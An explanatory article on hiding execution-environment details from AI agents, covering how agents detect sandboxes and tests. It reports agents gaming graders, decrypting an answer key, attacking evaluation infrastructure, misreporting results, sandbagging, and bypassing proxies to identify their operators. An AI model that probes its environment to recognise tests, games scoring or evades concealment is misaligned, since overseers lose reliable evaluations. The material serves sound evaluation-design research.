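# Restricting what AI agents can learn about their own execution environment

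## What can an agent inspect, and why would anyone hide it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps using tools, such as a shell (a program that takes typed commands), a web browser, or an API through which it calls other software. The agent's execution environment is the machine these tools act on, including its files, running programs, network connections and clock. An agent that can run commands there can list files, look up the machine's name or read the date. Some of what it finds has less to do with its task than with where it is running, who put it there and whether the work is real. Observation restrictions are measures that limit what an agent can learn in this way. Operators use them both in tests and in deployment, when the agent does real work.

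### How an agent sees a machine

The language model only produces text, and a program around it, the harness, interacts with the machine. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to run `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of tool calls before the model gives the user a final answer.

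During a task, the model learns about the machine only through the harness, usually as text. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, describes the whole interface as a call that takes a name and an input and returns a string. The interface doesn't show whether a container, a phone or a game emulator produced the string, though the string's contents may well show it.

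An agent can receive information about its environment before it runs anything. Codex's opening prompt includes the current working directory, which in Bolin's example is `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5` and contains the author's user name. The prompt also describes the file permissions and network access of the agent's shell.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that practitioners confuse "harness" with "scaffold", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as synonyms. Anthropic does separate the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which supplies test tasks, records each step and grades the result. "Harness" on its own normally means the agent harness.

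### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what an agent can affect outside it. Most agent sandboxes are containers, virtual machines or a mix of the two.

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the computer. These processes have their own file tree, hostname, list of running programs and network connection. They share the host computer's kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and hardware, so an agent that checks the kernel version in a plain container sees the host's. Containers start quickly from a template, called an image, so they are easy to discard and replace. *SeClaw* (2026), a system that generates security tests for agents, starts a fresh Docker container for every run, with the files, software packages, environment variables and tools that the task specifies. It destroys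 the container afterwards so that nothing left over affects a later run.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer. A program called a hypervisor supplies a virtual processor, disk and network card, and a complete operating system with its own kernel runs on top of them. A virtual machine is usually more strongly separated from the host than a container is, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. Slimmed-down versions reduce this overhead. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Cloudflare's Moltworker as running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a "micro-VM" that disappears when the task ends. Virtual hardware can reveal that the machine is virtual, since the disk or motherboard often carries the name of the hypervisor's maker.

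### The channels

An agent with a shell can learn about its environment through at least seven channels. It can read most of them with a single command and no special privileges.

- Hostname and user names. The command `hostname` might return `annas-laptop` on a personal computer. In a Docker container the default is a meaningless string of twelve characters.
- Files and environment variables. Environment variables are named settings that programs read when they start. A folder called `graders`, or a variable called `EVAL_RUN_ID`, would point to a test.
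- Running processes. A list of running programs may include a tool that records everything the agent does, and may lack the mail client and browser of a computer that somebody uses.
- Hardware and kernel identifiers. On many Linux machines rented from Amazon the kernel's version string ends in `aws`.
- Cloud metadata services. Cloud providers run a small web service, at a fixed internal address, from which a rented machine can fetch its own region, hardware type and sometimes temporary credentials.
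- Network names and certificates. A server proves its identity on an encrypted connection with a certificate that lists its domain names, and the certificate of an internal server may name the organisation that runs the test.
- Clocks. A computer that started forty seconds ago, yet supposedly holds a company's years-old project, looks like a prop.

Computer security has long dealt with this kind of leak, because malicious software often checks whether an analyst is watching before it does any harm. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies the lesson to agents. It notes that file access can expose parts of the test harness, process lists can expose monitoring tools, access to a clock lets an agent run timing checks, and a network connection lets it compare what it sees with the outside world.

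Few of these observations are conclusive on their own. Each is a cue that is more likely to appear in a test than in deployment, or the reverse, and its strength depends on how the two differ. Plenty of real work now runs in containers and on rented virtual machines, so finding a virtual machine is weak evidence of a test. Traces of ordinary use may be stronger evidence. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) collected 450 artefacts that AI software leaves on a computer, including assistants' configuration folders, stored models and environment variables, and looked for them in seven malware-analysis sandboxes and on three reference computers with AI tools installed. Traditional checks for virtual machines did not reliably separate the two groups, but twelve of the artefacts did, appearing on the reference computers and in none of the sandboxes.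 Three computers are a small sample of real use, but the result suggests that disguising the virtual hardware solves only part of the problem if the machine is otherwise bare.

### Restricting action and restricting observation

Most sandbox rules were written to prevent damage by limiting what an agent can do. An action restriction like this might stop an agent from deleting a file, while an observation restriction would stop it from seeing that the file exists. The two are easy to confuse because a single configuration setting can impose either or both.

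Codex's list of writable folders restricts what the agent can do. It stops the agent from changing files elsewhere but does not, on its own, stop it from reading them. Anthropic's handling of code repository credentials instead restricts what the agent can see. When Anthropic's service sets up a sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to copy in the code and configures the connection in advance, so the agent can fetch and upload code without handling the token.

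Blocking network access limits both what an agent can do and what it can observe. Without a connection, the agent cannot attack other machines or send data out. It also cannot check the date against an outside server, find out whether the company in its instructions exists, or look up the answer to its task. An operator who cuts the connection purely for containment therefore restricts observation too, perhaps unintentionally. The block can also give the agent a new cue about its environment, because the harness returns the error message from a failed connection to the model like any other output.

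### Reasons for hiding

One reason to restrict observation is to keep tests valid. Developers and governments use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the results are informative only if the model would behave the same way in deployment. Evaluation awareness threatens that. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, define it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and separate it from a model's propensity to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applies the term to models that both recognise a test and act on it. The narrower definition suits the study of environments better, because hiding a hostname may make a test harder to recognise but does not change what a model would do once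 it had recognised one.

Current models can tell tests from real use fairly well. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to classify each one. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1; the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. However, the models were reading finished records and answering a direct question, and they may notice less in the middle of a task.

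Models also don't always mention what they have noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's figures for two successive Anthropic models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Testers who only searched the models' reasoning for remarks about tests would have concluded that awareness was declining. Awareness that a model does voice can also prevent an assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one frontier model because it voiced its awareness too often for the results to be reliable.

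A model that recognizes a test can distort the result in either direction. It may behave well because it believes somebody is watching, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may sandbag (deliberately underperform). Aonzo and colleagues compare this with a student who does badly on purpose because a high mark would bring harder exams. A model would have a similar motive if it expected a strong score to bring tighter oversight or block its release.

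Another reason to hide information is to keep answers and scoring code out of the agent's reach. Even an agent that doesn't know it is being tested may open a file containing the solution while looking for the quickest way to finish a task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In a well-known case of contamination, some agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair faults in real software, searched the project's version history and found the repair that a human programmer had later made. Anthropic saw something similar in its internal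 tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left over from earlier attempts.

Agents can also get answers over the network. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, caught models looking up benchmark questions online. According to NIST, it found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15%. It is hard to say how much of that drop came from preventing cheating, because blocking a whole site can also cut off material that an agent might legitimately use. Cheating is fairly common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI's cybersecurity tests, and AISI notes that models have attacked evaluation infrastructure to find the scoring functions. Some test designers keep scoring material away from the agent. *AcademiClaw* (2026), a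 benchmark of tasks set by students, withholds the scoring rubric throughout a run.

Operators also have secrets to protect, in deployment as much as in tests. An agent such as OpenClaw needs API keys, account credentials and local files to do its work, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out, so it has access to what an attacker would most like to have. In an earlier design of Anthropic's service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker could use prompt injection, which means planting text that the model mistakes for an instruction, and needed only to get Claude to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could then open new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower powers, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with a limited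 token, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

The operator's identity can be sensitive too. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, a sandboxed OpenClaw agent worked out the institute's name. The paper notes that many evaluations need outside services AISI does not control, so an agent could pass on what it has learned in its requests to them.

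These purposes require very different amounts of hiding. An operator can list its access tokens, and a test designer knows which files contain the answers, but nobody can list everything that might suggest a test. Even the task may suggest one. The UK AISI case study observes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so a well-informed model could reasonably be suspicious whatever the machine looked like. Hiding for the sake of validity is therefore a matter of degree. It also makes the agent less useful, because an agent uses the same commands to find its way around a job as to find out where it is. A programmer's agent needs the file tree and the list of installed packages, and often the version history. Whether a restriction is worth imposing depends on how much harder it makes a test to recognise and how much it reduces the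 agent's usefulness.

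## What have agents found out about their sandboxes?

On 20 April 2026 AISI published the results of an experiment in which it asked an agent, OpenClaw, to investigate its own sandbox. AISI ran the agent on its own research platform. At first OpenClaw had no access to outside networks and could reach only internal proxies, relay servers that passed its requests on to language models. AISI told it to use its tools to learn as much as it could about how it had got there and for what purpose.

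### What OpenClaw learned

AISI lists five discoveries that the agent made from inside the sandbox. The first was the institute's name, which appeared in domain names in the network configuration and in servers' certificates.

OpenClaw also inferred the full name of the employee who was running it. It did so from a username in the container's DNS settings, which tell a machine how to look up network addresses. The username may have been there because shared platforms often give each user a named area, and that name can then appear in the settings of every container in the area. The label helps administrators see whose work is whose, but it is easy to forget that a program inside the container can read it too.

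Hardware identifiers and system version strings revealed which cloud provider the institute was using and the specific hardware it had rented.

OpenClaw made the fourth discovery by reading its own configuration files, from which it reconstructed how the institute routes and authenticates its calls to language models. An agent program needs such a file to find its model. The agent could read its harness's settings because the harness ran inside the sandbox, next to the tools. This kind of discovery matters for security as well as for the validity of tests. AISI notes that an agent could use what it learns to identify weak points, including ways of sending data out.

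The last discovery went well beyond the agent's own deployment. A single API call returned the names of over a thousand fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Researchers tend to name such models after their projects, and OpenClaw used the list to put together a chronology of the institute's research themes, which AISI describes as accurate. The call presumably went through the proxies, the one connection the experimenters could not cut, because OpenClaw needed them to reach its model. But an agent doesn't need a list of every model on the platform, so this looks like the easiest of the five leaks to close without making the agent less useful.

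OpenClaw inferred that it was being tested by combining the nature of its deployment with background knowledge of AISI's work, since none of these facts stated it directly. The background knowledge mattered a good deal. AISI is well known for testing AI models, so its domain name is a very strong cue to any model with that knowledge. A model without it would have learned much less from the same certificate, and a retailer's name in the same place would, if anything, have suggested ordinary use.

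### What happened when the institute hid more

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round of prompting, but reported that the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information.

In one round, AISI added another proxy layer to hide its internal addresses, which ended in `aisi.org.uk` and so identified the institute to any agent that read them. OpenClaw then saw only dummy API keys and dummy addresses for the language models. The agent bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to external services, and identified the institute from the domain names in their certificates. The experiment had begun with all outside connections blocked except those to the model proxies, and AISI does not explain which services the agent could reach by this stage.

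The agent no longer saw real addresses where it had previously found them, and AISI does not report that the agent recovered any real keys. But the countermeasure failed to hide who was running the test. A proxy conceals an address only if the agent has no other route to a server that reveals the same name. The institute's name was in at least two kinds of place from the start, and the agent needed only one that the experimenters had left open. AISI doesn't say which of the other four discoveries survived the later rounds, so the experiment can't show which kinds of information are hardest to hide. The institute did not conclude that it should simply remove more, because it warns that an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

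Because agents are persistent, an operator can find out what a sandbox reveals by putting a capable agent inside and asking it. In July 2026, AISI published a case study of a similar approach, in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.

### Other agents and other platforms

The experiment shows that an agent could find the information, but not how often agents in general would. AISI tested one agent on one platform, and its staff asked the agent to explore, then asked again after each change. They did not compare it with agents given an ordinary task and no such instruction. AISI also reports no success rate over repeated runs, so the agent's discoveries may reflect a typical run or an unusually good one.

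Other researchers have found similar weaknesses elsewhere, so some of these gaps are narrower than they look. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) covers six OpenClaw-type agents and more than 1,200 rounds of adversarial interaction. In reconnaissance attacks, the attacker tries to get the agent to gather information about its surroundings. These attacks succeeded 50% of the time against ArkClaw and MaxClaw, 71% against OpenClaw, 93% against AutoClaw and 100% against KimiClaw and QClaw. The percentages are consistent with as few as fourteen test cases per agent. With that few, one case would move a score by seven points, so the ranking of the six means little. Across the agents, attacks succeeded more often in the early, exploratory stages than in later ones such as gaining extra privileges or sending data out. One likely reason is that a request to look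 around resembles ordinary work, so an agent has little reason to refuse it.

Like AISI's platform, many other test environments seem to leave things for an agent to find. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures how agents exploit flaws in their tests. Its baseline environment imitates common practice, with no extra weaknesses planted. The scoring scripts sit alongside the agent's workspace, and information about the task sits next to the files that the agent has to read. The paper notes that SWE-bench also keeps test files in a workspace that the agent can read. The benchmark's hardened version reduces file access and protects the paths that scoring depends on, steps that the paper calls technically straightforward but rare in current public benchmarks. An agent in a typical public benchmark may therefore need much less ingenuity than OpenClaw did.

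An instruction to explore also seems to produce consistent behaviour. In *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026), agents studied an environment to prepare for tasks they had not yet seen. They nearly always began by listing the files, counting the documents or checking which apps were available before they opened anything. They did this in all 93 runs of one group and all 73 of another. In nearly all the runs where the question arose, they also recorded which resources were unavailable. Some agents tested claims in the environment's documentation against the data they could see. Nobody was trying to hide anything from these agents, but the same habits would help an agent in a disguised sandbox, because it would record a blocked connection and notice a document that contradicted the files around it.

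### Do agents look without being asked?

Probing means taking actions to learn about the environment rather than to advance the task. An agent can also pick up cues without probing. A coding agent that lists a project's files to fix a bug will see whatever else is in the folder, and its opening prompt may already have told it the machine's username. The OpenClaw experiment can't show how common probing is, because exploring the environment was the assigned task.

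Some evidence comes from AISI's cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment, by breaking into software within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action that goes outside those limits or breaks an explicit rule as cheating. All the models tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. A monitoring model found the attempts by reading the records of the runs and may have missed some, so AISI treats the figures as lower bounds. The rates showed no clear trend with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that they depend heavily on how each developer trains its models.

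Some of this cheating involved probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the solution, or attacking the system the model was running on. The cheating rates are a poor guide to how often agents probe, because they include internet searches for published solutions, which reveal little about a sandbox, and leave out inspection that breaks no rule, such as reading a hostname. An agent whose job is to break into a machine is also likely to inspect its surroundings more than one drafting a letter, because its work requires examining machines closely.

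One of these tests was impossible to solve because the institute had accidentally misconfigured it. The model kept trying to cheat, and even wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it did no damage. The model evidently treated the infrastructure as a possible way to finish the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents showed a similar interest on a much larger scale when they hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds that the agents seemed to carry out the attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

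### The BrowseComp case

Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its task was only to answer a question by searching. Anthropic described the case in March 2026. Its diagram of the run shows that the model began with a legitimate search, became suspicious, identified the benchmark and then decrypted the answer key.

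According to The Decoder, Claude identified the benchmark by working through a list of known ones, ruling out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then sent sub-agents, copies of the model with narrower assignments, to search for BrowseComp and for how its designers had protected the answers. The answers were encrypted, but the method and the key were both in publicly available code. Claude's web tool could not process the first copy of the encrypted file it found, but, as with AISI's proxy, another route was open. Claude found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

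The effect on the published scores was small. Claude's best single-agent BrowseComp score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% when Anthropic corrected its system card, the document that describes the model and its test results. An improved detection process had found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way, and Anthropic marked them as wrong. In the multi-agent version, the process flagged eleven questions. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still answered eight of them correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These corrections do not show how often the model recognised the benchmark, because a model can use a leaked answer without suspecting that it is being tested.

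Claude compared its question with published tests and found the rest of what it needed on the public web. None of this depended on a hostname, a process list or a clock, so even a perfectly disguised sandbox would not have prevented it. Restricting what Claude could fetch would have made more difference, but a web browsing test has to allow a lot of web access.

### Why agents look, and how to count it

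In most of these examples, the agents seem to have been looking for a way to succeed, not trying to find out whether they were being tested. But an agent that finds a scoring script learns that it is being scored, whatever it was looking for, so the difference matters less for sandbox design than it might seem.

Agents sometimes ask, unprompted, whether their environment is real. During another of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 targeted real software developers with fake accounts and code containing hidden malware. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute published parts of the agent's reasoning in which it explicitly weighed whether its environment was real. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access, so it had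 not escaped from a sandbox. He finds it unsurprising that agents attacked real targets, because the institute had also switched off the AI developers' own filters against cyber misuse.

Unprompted probing is hard to count, though. A model's reasoning is an incomplete record of its behavior. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning and did not consistently admit to it when asked afterwards. Researchers can look at the actions instead, but the same command may be a routine step in one task and a probe in another.

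Even explicit remarks about the environment are ambiguous. *Trilemma* (2026) places agents in a simulated company where every employee has an AI assistant, and uses judge models to label reasoning that treats the situation as an evaluation, including remarks about a simulated clock and doubts about whether the people are real. A simple search for such remarks also picks up sentences that are true within the simulation. For example, an agent that writes that a colleague's messages come from another AI agent may be describing the office correctly. A judge that knows the facts of the simulated world therefore rereads each sentence in context and decides whether the agent was treating the situation as an evaluation. A count of environment checks would need a similar step, in which a judge that knows what the task required excludes the commands that any competent worker would have run.

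## Do agents behave differently when they recognise a test?

Hiding signs of a test from an agent makes the result more valid only if the agent would act differently on recognising the test. An agent that would act the same either way can learn its sandbox's hostname, owner and purpose without affecting the result. LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency evaluation invariance. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many models do not. Some behave better when they recognise a test, while others behave worse.

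### Warnings in tests and in real work

The most direct comparison is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. It measured the difference between a model's success in an evaluation and its success in comparable decisions in production, OpenAI's term for deployment. This section takes the study's detailed figures from a news report, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The evaluation tested whether agents respect warnings, and the production cases came from anonymised Codex records.

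All six models in the study did worse in the evaluation than in production, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though one might expect a model to be more careful when it thinks someone is grading it. In 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation runs, depending on the model, the models said in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. The production figures are false alarms, which shows that real work can look like a test too.

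The gap may have causes other than evaluation awareness. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to production cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Developers also tend to build safety tests around known failures, so the warnings in a test may be harder to handle than those a programmer's agent ordinarily meets. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* uses the term "eval-deployment mismatch" for cases where a model believes a test is real but acts differently in deployment because the test represented the job poorly. In its example, the test has a model design a company's security infrastructure, but the operator will use the model in a different cybersecurity role. Hiding the sandbox would not reduce this kind of gap.

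The evaluation seems to have underestimated how often a model would respect a warning, but it still gave some indication of which models would do so more often. In a later post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI says that models with better scores in the evaluation also tended to do better in production.

### What the agent thinks the test is for

The agents' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. They succeeded in 46.1% of all evaluation runs, according to Infobae. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed the opposite, that it was about resisting prompt injection.

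An agent that misidentifies what a test measures can fail it while trying to be safe. Suppose an agent is tidying a database and a tool returns a message telling it not to delete a certain table. The agent stops if it thinks the test is about warnings, but if it thinks the test is about prompt injection, it assumes an attacker planted the message to divert it from the user's request and deletes the table. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

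Those success rates are only correlated with the agents' guesses. A vaguely worded warning might both look more like an injection and be easier to ignore, in which case the guess would not be the cause. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that they explain the whole gap in success rates. Even the agents that guessed correctly failed in more than a third of runs.

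*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds a similar split in a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on FORTRESS, a dataset for testing models' safeguards. In some remarks the model treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and in others as a test of its boundaries. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it thought the test was about ability. This gap appeared under every steering condition in the experiment (steering means altering a model's internal activity while it runs). Both kinds of remark would count as evaluation awareness, so a single awareness score would hide the difference.

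OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. It found that such reasoning increased in o3 and later models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. A model that has learned to infer what will be rewarded will sometimes infer wrongly, and an unusual safety test makes such mistakes easy.

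### One line added to a prompt

Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), tested Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, in a honeypot, an environment that offers the agent a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for Fable 5.1, the previous version, barely changed, from 57% without the sentence to 53% with it. Fable 5.2 seemed to peralice to be the first model whose cheating depended on whether it had been told it was in a test.

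This appears to contradict OpenAI's result, where simply announcing an evaluation made no significant difference, but peralice's sentence also strongly hints at the objective. A model that reads "measures agent behaviour" and then finds an obvious way to cheat can easily work out what the benchmark is measuring. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of knowing what it is for. Testing a version of the sentence that stopped after "benchmark" would have helped to separate them.

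The evidence is also thin. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The measurements are expensive, so peralice tested only the most telling change from earlier experiments, in one environment where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat. The sentence is very obvious and unlike anything a model would normally find in a prompt. The post was originally titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice renamed it and became less sure of that description after a comment from another user, Tim Hua.

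The rest of the post suggests how such sensitivity could affect a test. On a wider benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of its runs overall, and in almost none in most environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated in about 30%. For a while peralice thought Anthropic might have solved this kind of cheating, and that the few runs marked as cheating were grading errors. But Fable 5.2 had in fact cheated in those runs, by describing its solutions as using numbers that were slightly but materially different from the ones in its code.

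As a check, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark of command-line work. The task had flaws that an agent could exploit, but it was not a honeypot. peralice raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 cheated by doing an unusual amount of work outside the function that the test measured and by tuning its program to the evaluation cases. In peralice's judgment, it seems to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A developer who had tested it only on honeypots would have greatly overestimated how well it behaves.

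### Why the bias changes direction

Agents behaved worse in OpenAI's evaluation than in production, while Fable 5.2 behaved better when told about a benchmark. Earlier work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is consistent with the Fable result. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting this awareness reduced it.

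One plausible explanation is that the right answer is more obvious in some tests than in others. A model that suspects it is being tested for covert harm can easily infer what the examiners want to see, so recognising the test pushes it towards good behaviour. A warning in a tool's output is more ambiguous, because a careful agent should obey some such messages and ignore others. In that case, recognising the test helps only if the agent correctly guesses what the test measures.

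Training also affects how agents respond to signs of a test. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including malformed ones that mostly taught it to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes the resulting model, which the researchers named Hacker Opus. On tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it in a prompt that it would be graded and placing a clearly visible grader in its environment. Ordinary models have had much less of this training, so Hacker Opus is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

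In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic discusses why a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It adds that humans could instruct a model to do this on tests of dangerous capabilities. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) points to recent results in which models showed less ability on evaluations that seemed to be about safety than on those that seemed to be about capability. A model that recognises a test could therefore appear both safer in its conduct and less capable than it is, and both errors would encourage a developer to release it.

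Different models can react in opposite ways to a more realistic test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that making simulated audits more realistic raised the measured level of concerning behaviour for three models and lowered it for GPT-5.5. So a tester can't assume that a more convincing environment will always reveal more misconduct.

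### What Anthropic knows about its own models

In the Risk Report, Anthropic says that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect. Business Standard reports that the company has the same worry about monitoring. If models understand their oversight better than researchers think, the company can be less confident that they cannot exploit gaps in it. Anthropic's recent tests use realistic infrastructure and scenarios based on real internal transcripts, but it also intends to keep pursuing other arguments for safety.

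For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review the transcripts of an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, where 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

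These scores are more relevant to judging the value of hiding than a count of spoken remarks would be, because they include awareness that the model never voices and require a link to its behaviour. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did. In most of the 43%, the model could have behaved better than it would have in deployment, or it could have played along with an implausible story because nothing seemed to be at stake. These two possibilities would call for opposite corrections to the audit's results. cheema also finds the prevalence unclear because of confusing wording and incomplete disclosure.

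### How much could hiding correct?

If an agent recognises the test in a share *r* of runs, and misbehaves at rate *a* in those runs and rate *u* in the others, the measured misbehaviour rate will be *ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*. If *u* is also the rate in deployment, the error is *r*(*a* − *u*). Hiding the environment from the agent reduces *r*, so it reduces the error most when *a* and *u* are far apart.

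The Fable experiment gives rough values for the two rates. For Fable 5.2, *a* is 7% and *u* is 34%. If it recognised 80% of runs, the measured misbehaviour rate would be about 12%, roughly a third of the true rate. Hiding enough information to halve recognition would raise the measured rate to about 23%, which is still too low but much closer to the true rate. For Fable 5.1, the same reduction in recognition would only raise the measured rate from 53.8% to 55.4%. An operator might reasonably decide that such a small gain doesn't justify making the agent's work harder. The recognition rates here are invented for illustration, and 34% may itself be too low, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised some of the honeypots without any announcement.

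OpenAI's result complicates the sum because *a* depends on what the agent thinks the test is for. Correct and incorrect guesses can push the score in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Hiding only some of the evidence might make the problem worse. If an operator removes the scoring script but leaves an obviously artificial sandbox, the agent still knows it is in a test but has fewer clues about the objective, so it may guess wrong more often. Telling the agent the objective would avoid that mistake, but the test would then measure whether the agent can follow a stated standard, not whether it would do so unprompted.

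An agent that finds no sign of a test may still behave differently than it would in deployment. Brazilek and Ornament discuss a covertly misaligned model that acts as though it is always in an evaluation and misbehaves only when it is certain that it is in deployment. For that model, *u* is as low as *a*, and removing cues from the sandbox changes nothing. To see it misbehave, the tester would have to supply convincing evidence of deployment.

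Hiding details of the machine may also do little to reduce *r* when the task itself reveals the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misconduct. It found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. In that setting, editing a few lines of the prompt would be an easier first step than disguising hardware.

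Before putting much work into concealment, an operator can check whether recognition matters for a particular model and test. The operator runs the test with and without a statement that it is an evaluation, and again with different stated objectives. If the results barely change, hiding the environment is unlikely to change them much either, at least for a model that treats the statement as true. The check needs repeating with each new model, as the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 shows.

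## How are names, files, hardware and networks hidden from an agent?

An operator hides something from an agent by changing what comes back when the agent looks for it. The operator can remove the fact, refuse the query, return a neutral value or return a plausible false one. These methods differ in what the agent can still infer. The table shows each method applied when an agent looks for the API key its harness uses to call the language model.

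| Operation | What the agent finds | What it can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | No key, because the harness runs on another machine | Very little, since many real systems look the same |
| Refuse | A key file and the message "Permission denied" | A key exists, and somebody is keeping it from the agent |
| Return a neutral value | The word `placeholder` where the key should be | Something outside the sandbox adds the real key |
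| Return a false value | A well-formed key that belongs to nobody | Nothing, unless it tries the key and the key fails |

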